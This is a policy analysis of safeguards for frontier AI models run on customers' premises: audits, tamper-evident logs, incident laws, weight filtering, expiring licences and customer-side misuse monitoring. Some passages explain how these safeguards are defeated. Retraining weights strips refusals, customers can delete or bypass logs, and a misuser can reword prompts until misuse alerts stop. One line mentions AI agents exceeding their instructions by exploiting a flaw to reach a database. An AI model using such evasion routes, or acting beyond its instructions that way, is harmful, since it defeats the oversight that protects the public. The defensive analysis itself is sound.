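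### Users, logs, audits and deletion

Mistral AI's on-site terms are a useful model for the other clauses because they are public and unusually detailed. They are designed mainly to make sure customers pay, so a safeguards team would have to adapt them.

Mistral AI requires a quarterly count of users or machines when a subscription limits their number. This would reveal that a customer with 500 licences has 700 users, but not that one of them is a contractor for someone else. For misuse oversight, the developer needs usage counts for each user and a list of the organisations the users work for.

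The terms set no period for keeping prompt logs, which would be a serious gap in a misuse contract. If a customer keeps logs for 30 days and the developer audits once a year, the auditor can read about 8% of the year's traffic.

The notice period can make this worse. Mistral AI gives ten business days' notice before it audits a direct customer, but thirty, or about six weeks, before it audits one that bought through a reseller. A reseller's customer that keeps logs for 30 days could follow its normal deletion schedule and, by the time the auditor arrived, have deleted every log it held when it received the notice. The contract should require the customer to stop deleting logs as soon as it receives notice.

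Both sets of terms allow one audit a year, during the contract and for a year after it ends, with access to premises and computer systems. For reseller customers, the audit covers compliance with the licence and with the duty to destroy copies. The licence requires customers to comply with all the other terms, so Mistral AI could argue that an audit may look for any breach. A customer could reply that the auditor may count copies but not read conversations. A developer that wants to use audits to look for misuse should say so in the audit clause and name the logs the auditor may read.

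The incident clause has a similar limitation. Customers must notify Mistral AI immediately if they suspect that someone has gained unauthorised access to its products or weights, and explain when it happened, what it affected and what they are doing about it. This does not cover an employee who uses the model to write ransomware, if that employee was authorised to access it. A misuse clause should cover such cases, and its reporting deadline should run from the customer's first reasonable suspicion. If the deadline ran from the end of an internal investigation, the customer could delay its report by investigating slowly.

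Mistral AI uses measures such as watermarks that can show whose copy of the weights has leaked. This could deter a customer from publishing the weights or selling them widely. It helps much less if the customer passes them to one partner who keeps them private, because Mistral AI would have to obtain that copy to trace it.

Mistral AI also reserves the right to suspend access, but says it has no access to the customer's infrastructure. Unless the product contains some technical control, such as a licence key that expires, suspending a customer that runs the model on its own machines amounts to asking it to stop. When the contract ends, the customer has seven days to destroy its copies and certify that it has done so. A research licence from Mistral AI also requires users to delete their copies permanently after termination. Both requirements depend on the user's honesty, though a false certificate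 would at least make a later court case easier.

A customer that objects to a seriously unfavourable change in the on-site terms can stay on the old version until its current term ends or for twelve months, whichever comes first. A developer that discovers a gap in its misuse clauses may therefore have to wait up to a year to close it for customers that object.

The General Services Administration, which runs much of the US government's purchasing, has an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Where it applies, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must report a material violation of the clause to the government within 72 hours, but a safeguards team needs the customer to report to the seller. The clause also defines a category of records that reveal how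 the government works. Usage counts for each user might well fall into it, so a developer should find out how it may use such records before relying on receiving them.

### What an audit of the logs can find

Suppose that a customer's log holds 1,000,000 sessions, 50 of them bad, and that an auditor reads 10,000 chosen at random. Each bad session has a 1% chance of being in the sample. In general, for a sample of *n* from *N* sessions with *K* bad ones, the chance of finding at least one is very nearly

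P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

which here is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to read about 58,000 sessions. At two minutes each, this would take more than 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad session. This is optimistic, because the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign split their work into pieces that looked legitimate. The table shows how the result changes with this and other assumptions. The auditor reads 10,000 sessions in every case.

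| Audit | Bad sessions within reach | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 50 | 39% |
| Random sample, but the auditor recognises only half of the bad sessions | 50 | 22% |
| Sample from the riskiest 50,000, which include 30 of the bad sessions | 30 | 99.9% |
| Sample from the riskiest 50,000, which include none of them | 0 | 0% |
| Random sample after the customer deletes 40 bad sessions | 10 | 10% |
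| Random sample after the customer deletes all 50 | 0 | 0% |

Targeting greatly reduces the number of sessions the auditor has to read, if it works. In the third row, a classifier picks out the riskiest 5% of sessions, which include 60% of the bad ones. The auditor could then have a 95% chance of success by reading about 4,750 sessions, a twelfth of the number a random sample needs. But a classifier that missed the attacker at the time may miss the same attacker at the audit, so the auditor should keep part of the sample random. With 8,000 sessions from the risky group and 2,000 from the rest, the chance of success is still above 99% if the classifier works as described. If it has missed all 50 bad sessions, the 2,000 sessions from the rest still give a 10% chance.

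The auditor also has to choose between sampling sessions and sampling people. Suppose that 20,000 employees have 50 sessions each, and that the only bad sessions are the 50 from one employee. Reading every session from 200 random employees takes as much effort as reading 10,000 random sessions, but has only a 1% chance of including the culprit. But an auditor who reads all of the culprit's sessions together is much more likely to understand them. A sensible auditor would sample sessions widely, then read the whole history of any user whose session looks odd.

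A clean result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the auditor reads 10,000 random sessions from a log of one million and finds nothing, the log could still contain up to about 300 bad sessions at the usual 95% confidence level. If the developer thought before the audit that there was a 10% chance that the customer had 50 bad sessions and a 90% chance that it had none, a clean result should only lower the 10% to about 6%.

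Log editing is the worst problem because a larger sample does not solve it. If a customer deletes all 50 bad sessions, the auditor could read every remaining line and find no misuse. The deletion would shrink the log by only 0.005%, which nobody would notice without an independent count of sessions.

Detecting later edits to the logs takes fairly little effort. The logging software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. At the end of each day, it sends the latest fingerprint to the developer or auditor. This reveals nothing useful about the conversations, but if the customer later changes or deletes an entry, the recalculated fingerprints will no longer match those sent. An air-gapped site could deliver the daily fingerprints on paper.

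The fingerprints protect only what the software recorded. A customer that controls the software could keep a session out of the log, or run a second copy of the model without a log. The fingerprints therefore work well against a manager who wants to hide an embarrassing incident after it happens, but not against an organisation that planned the misuse.

### Who should carry out the audit

The developer's staff are the best at recognising misuse. They have seen attacks on other customers and may spot the same tools in a new log. This would restore a little of the developer's ability to compare activity across customers, which it loses when models run on-premises. The staff can also use what they find to improve the safeguards.

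Customers have good reasons to keep the AI developer's staff out. A company that makes legal software may not want a potential competitor to read its staff's conversations. The developer's staff also have a conflict of interest, because their employer could lose a large account if they find something serious. An outside auditor is easier for the customer to accept and may already have the necessary security clearance, but is less likely to recognise an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces.

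Mistral AI can send either its own staff or an outside firm to a direct customer. For customers who bought through a reseller, it must use an outside firm that does not compete with the customer and has a professional duty of confidentiality. These terms protect the customer's secrets but do not make the auditor independent of Mistral AI, which chooses the firm and normally pays it. (A direct customer pays if the audit finds a breach, which gives it another reason to dispute the findings.)

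For misuse, an outside auditor trained by the developer seems the best compromise. The auditor would read the logs on site and take away only the findings that the contract allows, such as the number of suspected breaches and the techniques involved. With the customer's agreement, the developer can test the auditor's skill by planting, say, 20 artificial misuse sessions in the log. If the auditor finds ten, the developer should use the 22% in the table rather than the 39%. A report should also go to someone who does not profit from the sale, such as the developer's board, because a sales department could easily decide that a breach was minor.

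### What the law requires after an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

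These laws concern disasters more than everyday misuse. Under SB 53, critical incidents include the theft of model weights that results in death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of student data and citizens' records in the fifty-organisation case would probably not qualify. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would add little oversight to a deployment such as Claude Gov.

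The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

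The deadlines under these rules depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that cannot see an incident has little to report. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and the code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a hospital's systems fail after an attack, the developer may read about it the same day without knowing that the attacker used its model on a customer's premises. None of the three laws gives the developer a right to read that customer's logs.

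But the developer cannot ignore the problem. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that describes its monitoring of hosted traffic should therefore say that the description does not cover its on-site customers. The EU rules come closer to requiring developers to look for incidents. Companies that sign the code agree to consult sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easy for users and business customers to report incidents.

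The contract has to fill the gaps in the law's reporting requirements. Suppose a customer discovers a critical incident on 1 March 2027, and its contract gives it 30 days to tell the developer. If the customer takes all 30 days and the developer then takes the full 72 hours allowed under New York's law, the state will learn of the incident on 3 April, even though both met their deadlines. If the contract required notice within 24 hours, the state would learn of it by 5 March. The contract should also require notice of much smaller incidents than the law does, so that the developer can learn from the attempts that precede a catastrophe.

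## Choosing which model to deliver and keeping the power to withdraw it

Most contract clauses work only if the customer follows them. Before shipping, a developer decides how capable a model to deliver and whether it will stop working if the developer withdraws permission. These two technical choices rely less on the customer's honesty.

### Four models a developer could deliver

| Model | What an honest customer gives up | What retraining the weights could undo |
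|---|---|---|
| A less capable model | Quality on every hard task | Its refusals, but little of the gap in ability |
| An older model | The newest abilities | The same |
| A version trained without dangerous material | Knowledge of the filtered subject and some neighbouring ones | Some of the filtering, at a cost that researchers are still measuring |
| The full model with refusal training | Nothing, apart from mistaken refusals | Nearly all of the refusal training |

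Anyone who can retrain a model's weights can undo its refusal training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and its refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%. The full model is therefore a poor choice for a customer who can read its weights, however well it refuses in a demonstration.

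### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its researchers simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They compared the resulting model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

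The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The retrained model never beat o3 in cybersecurity, and neither could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field.

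The cybersecurity result is the more useful one for deciding which model to deliver. Retraining barely improved the model, mostly because its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. This suggests that a model with modest general ability stays fairly modest even when attackers retrain it. But this was one test of one model by a company that wanted to release it, and the researchers say their training dataset was small and their tools simple.

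A result from 2025 is also weak evidence about a stronger model, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each model it ships. Few developers do anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

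OpenAI gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do. A company selling an on-site model may make the same comparison, but Wallace and colleagues warn that several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level, so the developer also needs an absolute limit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this limit should be lower for open-weight models because the developer has few ways to reduce the risk after release.

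### Training without the dangerous material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model that never learns dangerous biology is harder to misuse than one that learns it and has a safeguard added afterwards. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen", which was about 8% of the documents in the main training set. For a less strict version, they used a classifier in the final phase of training to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed.

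The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer, so they also used a harder set that left out questions other models could guess. The filtered models knew much less of this biology than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. This is a strong result for a cheap method, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and a customer with its own data centre could do far more.

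Filtering looks more fragile in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about a billion weights. At the largest size, training a filtered model on about 100,000 tokens of medical text brought it back to the unfiltered model's level. When the model had also been trained to predict medical text badly, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only about 0.01% of the original training text. The two teams used different models and different measures of recovery, so their token counts are not comparable. A developer that calls its model "tamper-resistant" should therefore say which test it means.

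The reason filtering works is also uncertain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite some of an unfiltered model's weights, without changing its answers, so that it relearns more slowly than the filtered model. Slow relearning in a test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing, and a different attack might be much faster.

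The amount of filtering matters too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model's biology scores were still in line with those of o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. A developer could truthfully say it had "reduced" dangerous training data even if the reduction made no measurable difference.

The model's access to files on a customer's premises is a further weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A research hospital's own documents might supply what the developer removed. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, largely prevented models from using information supplied this way. No combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied documents. Sealed weights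 would block retraining, so filtering and circuit breaking should protect a sealed model better than a readable one.

Filtering training data works well against dangers that depend on specialised facts. It probably works less well against cyberattacks, because much of the skill is ordinary programming. It can also remove knowledge that honest customers need. A hospital, for example, may want biology that a bank doesn't need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to limit this loss by removing individual words or fragments instead of whole documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest test, this roughly doubled the retraining an attacker needed compared with ordinary filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions an alternative that produces two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted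 users and one without it. A developer could then give the bank the restricted model and a vetted hospital the full one with sealed weights.

### Controls that can survive delivery

Once a customer can read the weights, the developer has no technical control left. If the weights stay sealed, it can keep several.

Encryption comes first, because the other controls depend on it. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, which protects them if a disk is stolen. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the developer also needs a trusted execution environment to protect them while the model runs.

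The developer can also block retraining by letting the customer send prompts but not change the weights. Most customers would lose little, since RAND (2024) notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights. Without this restriction, even an honest customer, such as a bank adapting a model to its own paperwork, could disable a safeguard without knowing it. O'Brien and colleagues found that retraining on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, although filtering remained effective.

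With signed updates, the machine runs only software that carries the developer's digital signature, so an administrator cannot swap the screening classifier for one that approves everything. The machine should also block older signed versions, which may contain flaws the developer has since fixed.

### How an expiring key works

Some companies already use licence files to control software that runs offline. Microsoft lets approved customers run speech recognition, translation and document-reading software without an internet connection. The licence file is the key that decrypts parts of the software, and the software cannot run after the expiry date Microsoft sets in the file. Cartesia, an AI developer, also offers an offline licence file. Neither product is a large language model, and both companies present these files as licensing tools, so they show that the mechanism is practical but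 not that it would stop a determined administrator.

For a language model with sealed weights, the process could go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and ships them to the customer.
2. The customer's machine proves that it is running approved software, and the developer releases the key to its protected hardware.
3. The developer also sends a signed licence that names the machine, the model version and an expiry date.
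4. While the model runs, the software keeps checking the licence against a clock that the customer cannot set back. If it checked only at start-up, a machine that nobody restarted could run indefinitely.
5. Before the licence expires, the machine produces a renewal request with its identity, its usage totals and a random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
6. The developer checks that the customer has met its obligations, such as allowing the last audit, and signs a new licence.
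7. If no valid licence arrives in time, the hardware erases the key. The encrypted weights stay on the disk, but nobody can run them.

At an air-gapped site, an employee has to carry the request out and the licence back in. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes this procedure for one of the company's products. The isolated system generates a usage report, a connected computer sends it to F5 and receives a licence, and someone takes the licence back to the isolated system, which verifies it. A ministry will want to read the report before it leaves the building, so it should be short and in plain text. Such a site also has no outside source of time, so the developer could license a number of tokens instead of a number of days. This would also limit how much a misuser could do.

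The length of the licence determines how quickly the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose the developer issues each new licence three days before the old one expires. If the developer decides on a random day to stop renewing, the model will keep running for an average of three days plus half the licence period.

| Licence period | Average time until the model stops | Longest time | Chance of at least one accidental stoppage in a year |
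|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 10 days | 41% |
| 30 days | 18 days | 33 days | 11% |
| 90 days | 48 days | 93 days | 4% |
| 365 days | 186 days | 368 days | 1% |

A connected site can renew every day, because the software can retry a failed renewal within minutes. For an air-gapped site that relies on a courier, renewing every 30 to 90 days seems sensible. Even 30 days is far too long to wait to interrupt an attack in progress, so the site still needs someone who can lock out a user immediately.

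### What happens to a hospital or bank

A failed renewal can harm customers even when nobody has misused the model. If it happens over a holiday weekend, staff at a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes may have to read them in full, with too few people on duty. A bank that uses it to review suspicious payments may have to either delay customers' payments or let fraud through.

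Customers have already lost hosted models this way. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The suspension ended on 1 July, after 19 days, but customers who used the models through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

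An on-site model with 60 days left on its licence could have kept running throughout the suspension. A hospital would welcome the uninterrupted service, but the developer could not have complied with an order that took effect immediately. Cornelißen describes on-site Claude as a cage that the customer has moved into its own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key.

A grace period after expiry would keep the model running when a renewal is late because, for example, the courier's car broke down. It would also give a misuser the same extra days after the developer refuses to renew, because the machine cannot distinguish the two cases. The developer therefore has to count those days as part of the time it takes to withdraw the model.

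A better option is for the developer to install a weaker fallback model alongside the strong one, with a much longer licence. The developer can choose a fallback that it would be willing to leave running in the wrong hands. If the main licence lapses, the hospital then gets worse summaries instead of none. The June suspension left Anthropic's other models running, so customers who had tested their work on an older Claude model could switch to it. Separate licences for each department or organisation would also help, because the developer could cut off one agency without affecting others that share its hardware.

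The contract should say when the developer may refuse to renew. A customer could reasonably accept immediate withdrawal for serious misuse but ask for several months' notice in a commercial dispute. Without such limits, the developer can also use a safeguard against misuse as leverage in price negotiations. Customers who cannot accept this dependence on the developer will probably choose an open-weight model instead.

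### Copies that withdrawal cannot reach

An expiring key controls only the machines that check it, so someone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model on software that ignores the licence. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft lists only two other things a thief needs: computing power, which it estimates costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and possibly two, had already leaked permanently. The study cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral AI.

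Each new site gives thieves another chance to steal the model's weights. If each site has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in any year, and the developer installs the model at 40 independent sites for three years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰, or about 45%. RAND adds that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. Refusing to renew a licence after a public leak would therefore inconvenience an honest hospital without affecting the thief.

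RAND's study of how to secure AI model weights identifies 38 methods of attack and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study addressed AI companies' own security, so a developer should ask which level each customer's site would reach. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make copying easier to notice, but on a customer's network, the operator would have to notice it. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) says that AWS runs AI Factories to the same security standards as its cloud. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities with strict partitions and one-way data links for defence against the most capable states, a standard that a bank's existing data centre is unlikely to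 meet.

### Matching the model to the arrangement

The developer should assess the most dangerous version of the model that the customer could produce. If the customer can read the weights, that is the model after determined retraining. It is the delivered model with its refusals bypassed if the weights are sealed and the seal holds.

| Result of worst-case testing | Arrangements the developer could accept |
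|---|---|
| No serious help with grave harm, even after retraining | Any, including readable weights |
| Serious help only after retraining | Sealed weights with retraining blocked and a licence of up to 90 days, or vendor-operated on site |
| Serious help as delivered, once someone gets past the refusals | Vendor-operated on site, with automatic screening, human review and a licence of a few days |
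| One stolen copy or unnoticed campaign could cause a catastrophe | Developer-hosted, or cloud-hosted with equally strong monitoring |

A filtered version may qualify for a higher row than the full model, but only if it passes the same test. If the results are unclear, the developer should use the stricter arrangement because, as Tse and colleagues point out, it can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

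## Monitoring for misuse inside the customer's boundary

A licence that expires after 30 days doesn't prevent misuse before then, so the developer also needs a way to find out what people are doing with the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps the conversations. Both companies designed their systems for models that run in their own or a cloud company's data centres. "Customer-controlled storage" usually means the customer's account with a cloud company, so the conversations may not be on the customer's premises. But monitoring on a customer's premises would need most of the same parts, so these systems are a useful guide to what it could achieve.

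### From 30-day retention to customer-held records

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5. The rule mainly affected business customers who had zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Thirty days is a minimum, and Anthropic may keep conversations longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it.

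Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected. Some could not adopt the models because they believed that letting Anthropic store the data would break privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a company that gives a new supplier access to sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. It also says that some companies must follow rules about who may read material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they want their own employees to review anything suspicious.

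OpenAI was the first to offer an alternative, previewing Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, says it needs some context over time. The two companies disagreed about who should hold that context.

Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's position on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in late November.

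CX Today's headline overstates the change, which is only in who keeps the data. The 30-day rule is still the default, and customers who use EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack points out.

Anthropic made one larger concession by letting eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications until EFS was ready. Real-time screening still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement after misuse, but it gave up the cross-request monitoring it had called necessary for these customers. "ZDR" in a contract for a Fable model could therefore mean either this temporary arrangement or EFS. An assessor should ask which one applies, because only EFS includes cross-request monitoring.

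### Following a stolen key through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose an intruder steals a bank employee's API key and spends two weeks using Claude to plan a break-in. Each request looks harmless on its own, so real-time screening lets it through.

The bank sets up storage in its own cloud account before any of this happens. A bank could choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys or fully automated review without choosing the others. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the bank for storing and moving the data.

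As the intruder works, the prompts and completions go into the bank's storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls this material "Sealed Safety Data". Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once it has arrived, according to Pogorelec. So the "zero" in zero data retention refers only to the provider. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia observes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that somebody still has to keep a record.

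Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the stored traffic, dropping the oldest requests as new ones arrive. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the window. The length matters for the stolen key because a seven-day window would never contain the whole two-week campaign.

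If the analysis finds a pattern, it creates an alert record called a Safety Case. The record contains no prompts or responses, so it can go into the bank's ordinary security-alert software without exposing client data to everyone who uses it. The record presumably identifies the sessions involved, since the bank's staff would need that information to look them up.

An analyst at the bank opens the case, reads the stored conversations and asks the employee about them. The employee knows nothing about them, so the analyst cancels the key. None of this requires anyone at Anthropic to read the conversations.

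The customer's encryption key protects the stored record, but the analysis software has to decrypt a conversation to examine it. In a typical cloud system, the customer gives the software permission to use the key, can see each use in a log and can withdraw the permission. During the analysis, the readable text is in the memory of a machine that someone else operates. Pogorelec reports that only automated systems have this access and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the content. A customer would need attestation to verify this, and would otherwise have to rely heavily on trust.

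Anthropic does not always run this analysis. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the whole data flow stays in that company's environment.

EFS also does not support every feature. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs under EFS and does not run sessions in its managed service for agents. Other features, such as file uploads and code execution in Anthropic's containers, may still be available, but EFS does not cover their data, which follows separate retention rules. An assessor should ask whether the monitoring covers these features, because the code an agent ran may be the clearest evidence of an attack.

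### How OpenAI's design differs

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one, including an appendix on retention. An assessor should obtain it, because the August announcement describes what each party receives but gives little detail on how the analysis works. The table compares the two systems as their developers run them.

| Step | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
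|---|---|---|
| Storage | The customer's cloud account | Customer-controlled storage under ZDR; a second option uses OpenAI's storage |
| Analysis | Automated, over a rolling window | Automated, across related interactions |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | The full alert |
| What the developer receives | The announcement does not say | The category and severity of the alert |
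| Investigation | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may share content with OpenAI |
| Developer's response | The announcement describes none | OpenAI can take enforcement action on the signal |

The most important difference is in the fourth row. If the stolen key belonged to an OpenAI customer, OpenAI would learn that the bank's account had produced, say, a severe cyberattack alert, but it could not read the conversation. Gogia describes this as the customer holding the case while the vendor holds the alert. OpenAI could still suspend the account. The bank could then appeal and, if it wished, send the relevant conversations to show that an authorised security test had caused the alert.

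The August announcement says that under OpenAI's second storage option, the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. The documentation describes an arrangement called Private Retention, in which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. That description does not say who holds the keys. The documentation also says that, for at least one service, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests". A sample is a poor basis for linking requests if it omits the ones that would reveal the pattern.

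OpenAI makes one firm exception to the rule that its staff see nothing. Even for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, it keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them. US law requires the reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A developer can therefore promise privacy and still keep a narrow right of human review, if it states that right in advance.

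### What the developer learns, and what it can do

Both systems restore monitoring across a single customer's requests, which is an improvement over the older form of ZDR. They only partly restore some of the other functions a developer has when it hosts the model, and they do not restore the rest.

It is unclear whether Anthropic receives any signal from EFS. Anthropic's announcement says flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". One customer quoted there says the logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". But a Wells Fargo endorsement on the same page says "Anthropic operates the detection", so on its own platform Anthropic could easily count the flags without reading any conversations. Another endorsement mentions rules on when a human may ever look, which suggests there may be exceptions. An assessor should ask Anthropic if it learns that a flag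 was raised, what kind it was and whether the customer dealt with it.

Anthropic's documentation says that, even under ZDR, the company may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. It does not make clear whether this applies to EFS. If it does, Anthropic has more data for investigations, and the customer has less privacy, than the company's announcement implies.

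Anthropic may have the right to suspend a customer that ignores alerts, but without a signal it would have no reason to use that right. OpenAI is better placed because its documentation also lets it impose Safety Retention on a particular customer, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can then keep the conversations its classifiers flag and have people read them. It must notify the customer in writing first, which would give a dishonest customer time to stop, so Safety Retention is better at ending misuse than at proving it.

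A developer could also build a deadline into the monitoring software. If nobody at the customer closed a severe alert within, say, 72 hours, the software would send the alert's category and severity to the developer. This would catch neglect, which is probably the most common failure. A customer that wanted to hide something would close the alert as a false alarm, so the developer would need the right to have an outside auditor examine a few closed cases each year.

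Neither company describes a way to compare activity across customers, and OpenAI's signal is too coarse to do it well. Suppose OpenAI receives 300 severe cyberattack alerts in a month, and five come from companies that the same intruder has entered. Those five have the same category and severity as the other 295. To find them, OpenAI would need something that links them, such as a fingerprint (a hash) of the malware file. Matching fingerprints would reveal the link without exposing a conversation, though an intruder could defeat this by changing a single byte in each copy of the file.

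Fingerprinting a network address may not hide it from the developer. The older and still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the developer could calculate the fingerprint of every one and find the matching address. Customers might accept this for an attacker's server but not for an employee's computer. Some will refuse to share anything that identifies people. Cognition, a company that sells AI software engineers, says that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side".

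The developer also learns very little to help it protect others. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use EFS data to train models or classifiers, so a technique the bank discovers will improve those systems only if the bank reports it. The contract could require a short report on each confirmed case that describes the technique but leaves out client data. Most banks already share such information with each other about ordinary cyberattacks, so this may be easier to negotiate than access to the logs.

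### Which misusers this would catch

This design works best against stolen credentials, because the customer is a victim, wants to know about the theft and can cancel the stolen key within minutes. Its main weakness is that an intruder who takes over an administrator's account might also reach the monitoring, and could then read the stored conversations, delete alerts or withdraw the encryption key. The customer should therefore keep the safety data in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

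Monitoring inside the customer's boundary is nearly as well suited to catching rogue employees, unless the culprit works on the team that receives the alerts and can close the case. Sending severe alerts to two departments, such as security and legal compliance, would make it harder for the culprit to do so.

EFS also looks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The customer should report such an incident to the developer even when it caused no damage, because the same fault may recur at other sites.

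The design works badly against a dishonest customer, and the alerts may help such a customer avoid detection. A customer that wants to develop malware could try one approach, wait for a Safety Case, change the wording and try again until the cases stopped. Hosted monitoring gives a misuser much less feedback, since the developer can watch an account for days before acting. Under PSP the customer can still learn from the alerts, but OpenAI sees them too. A run of severe alerts followed by silence would give OpenAI a reason to contact the customer.

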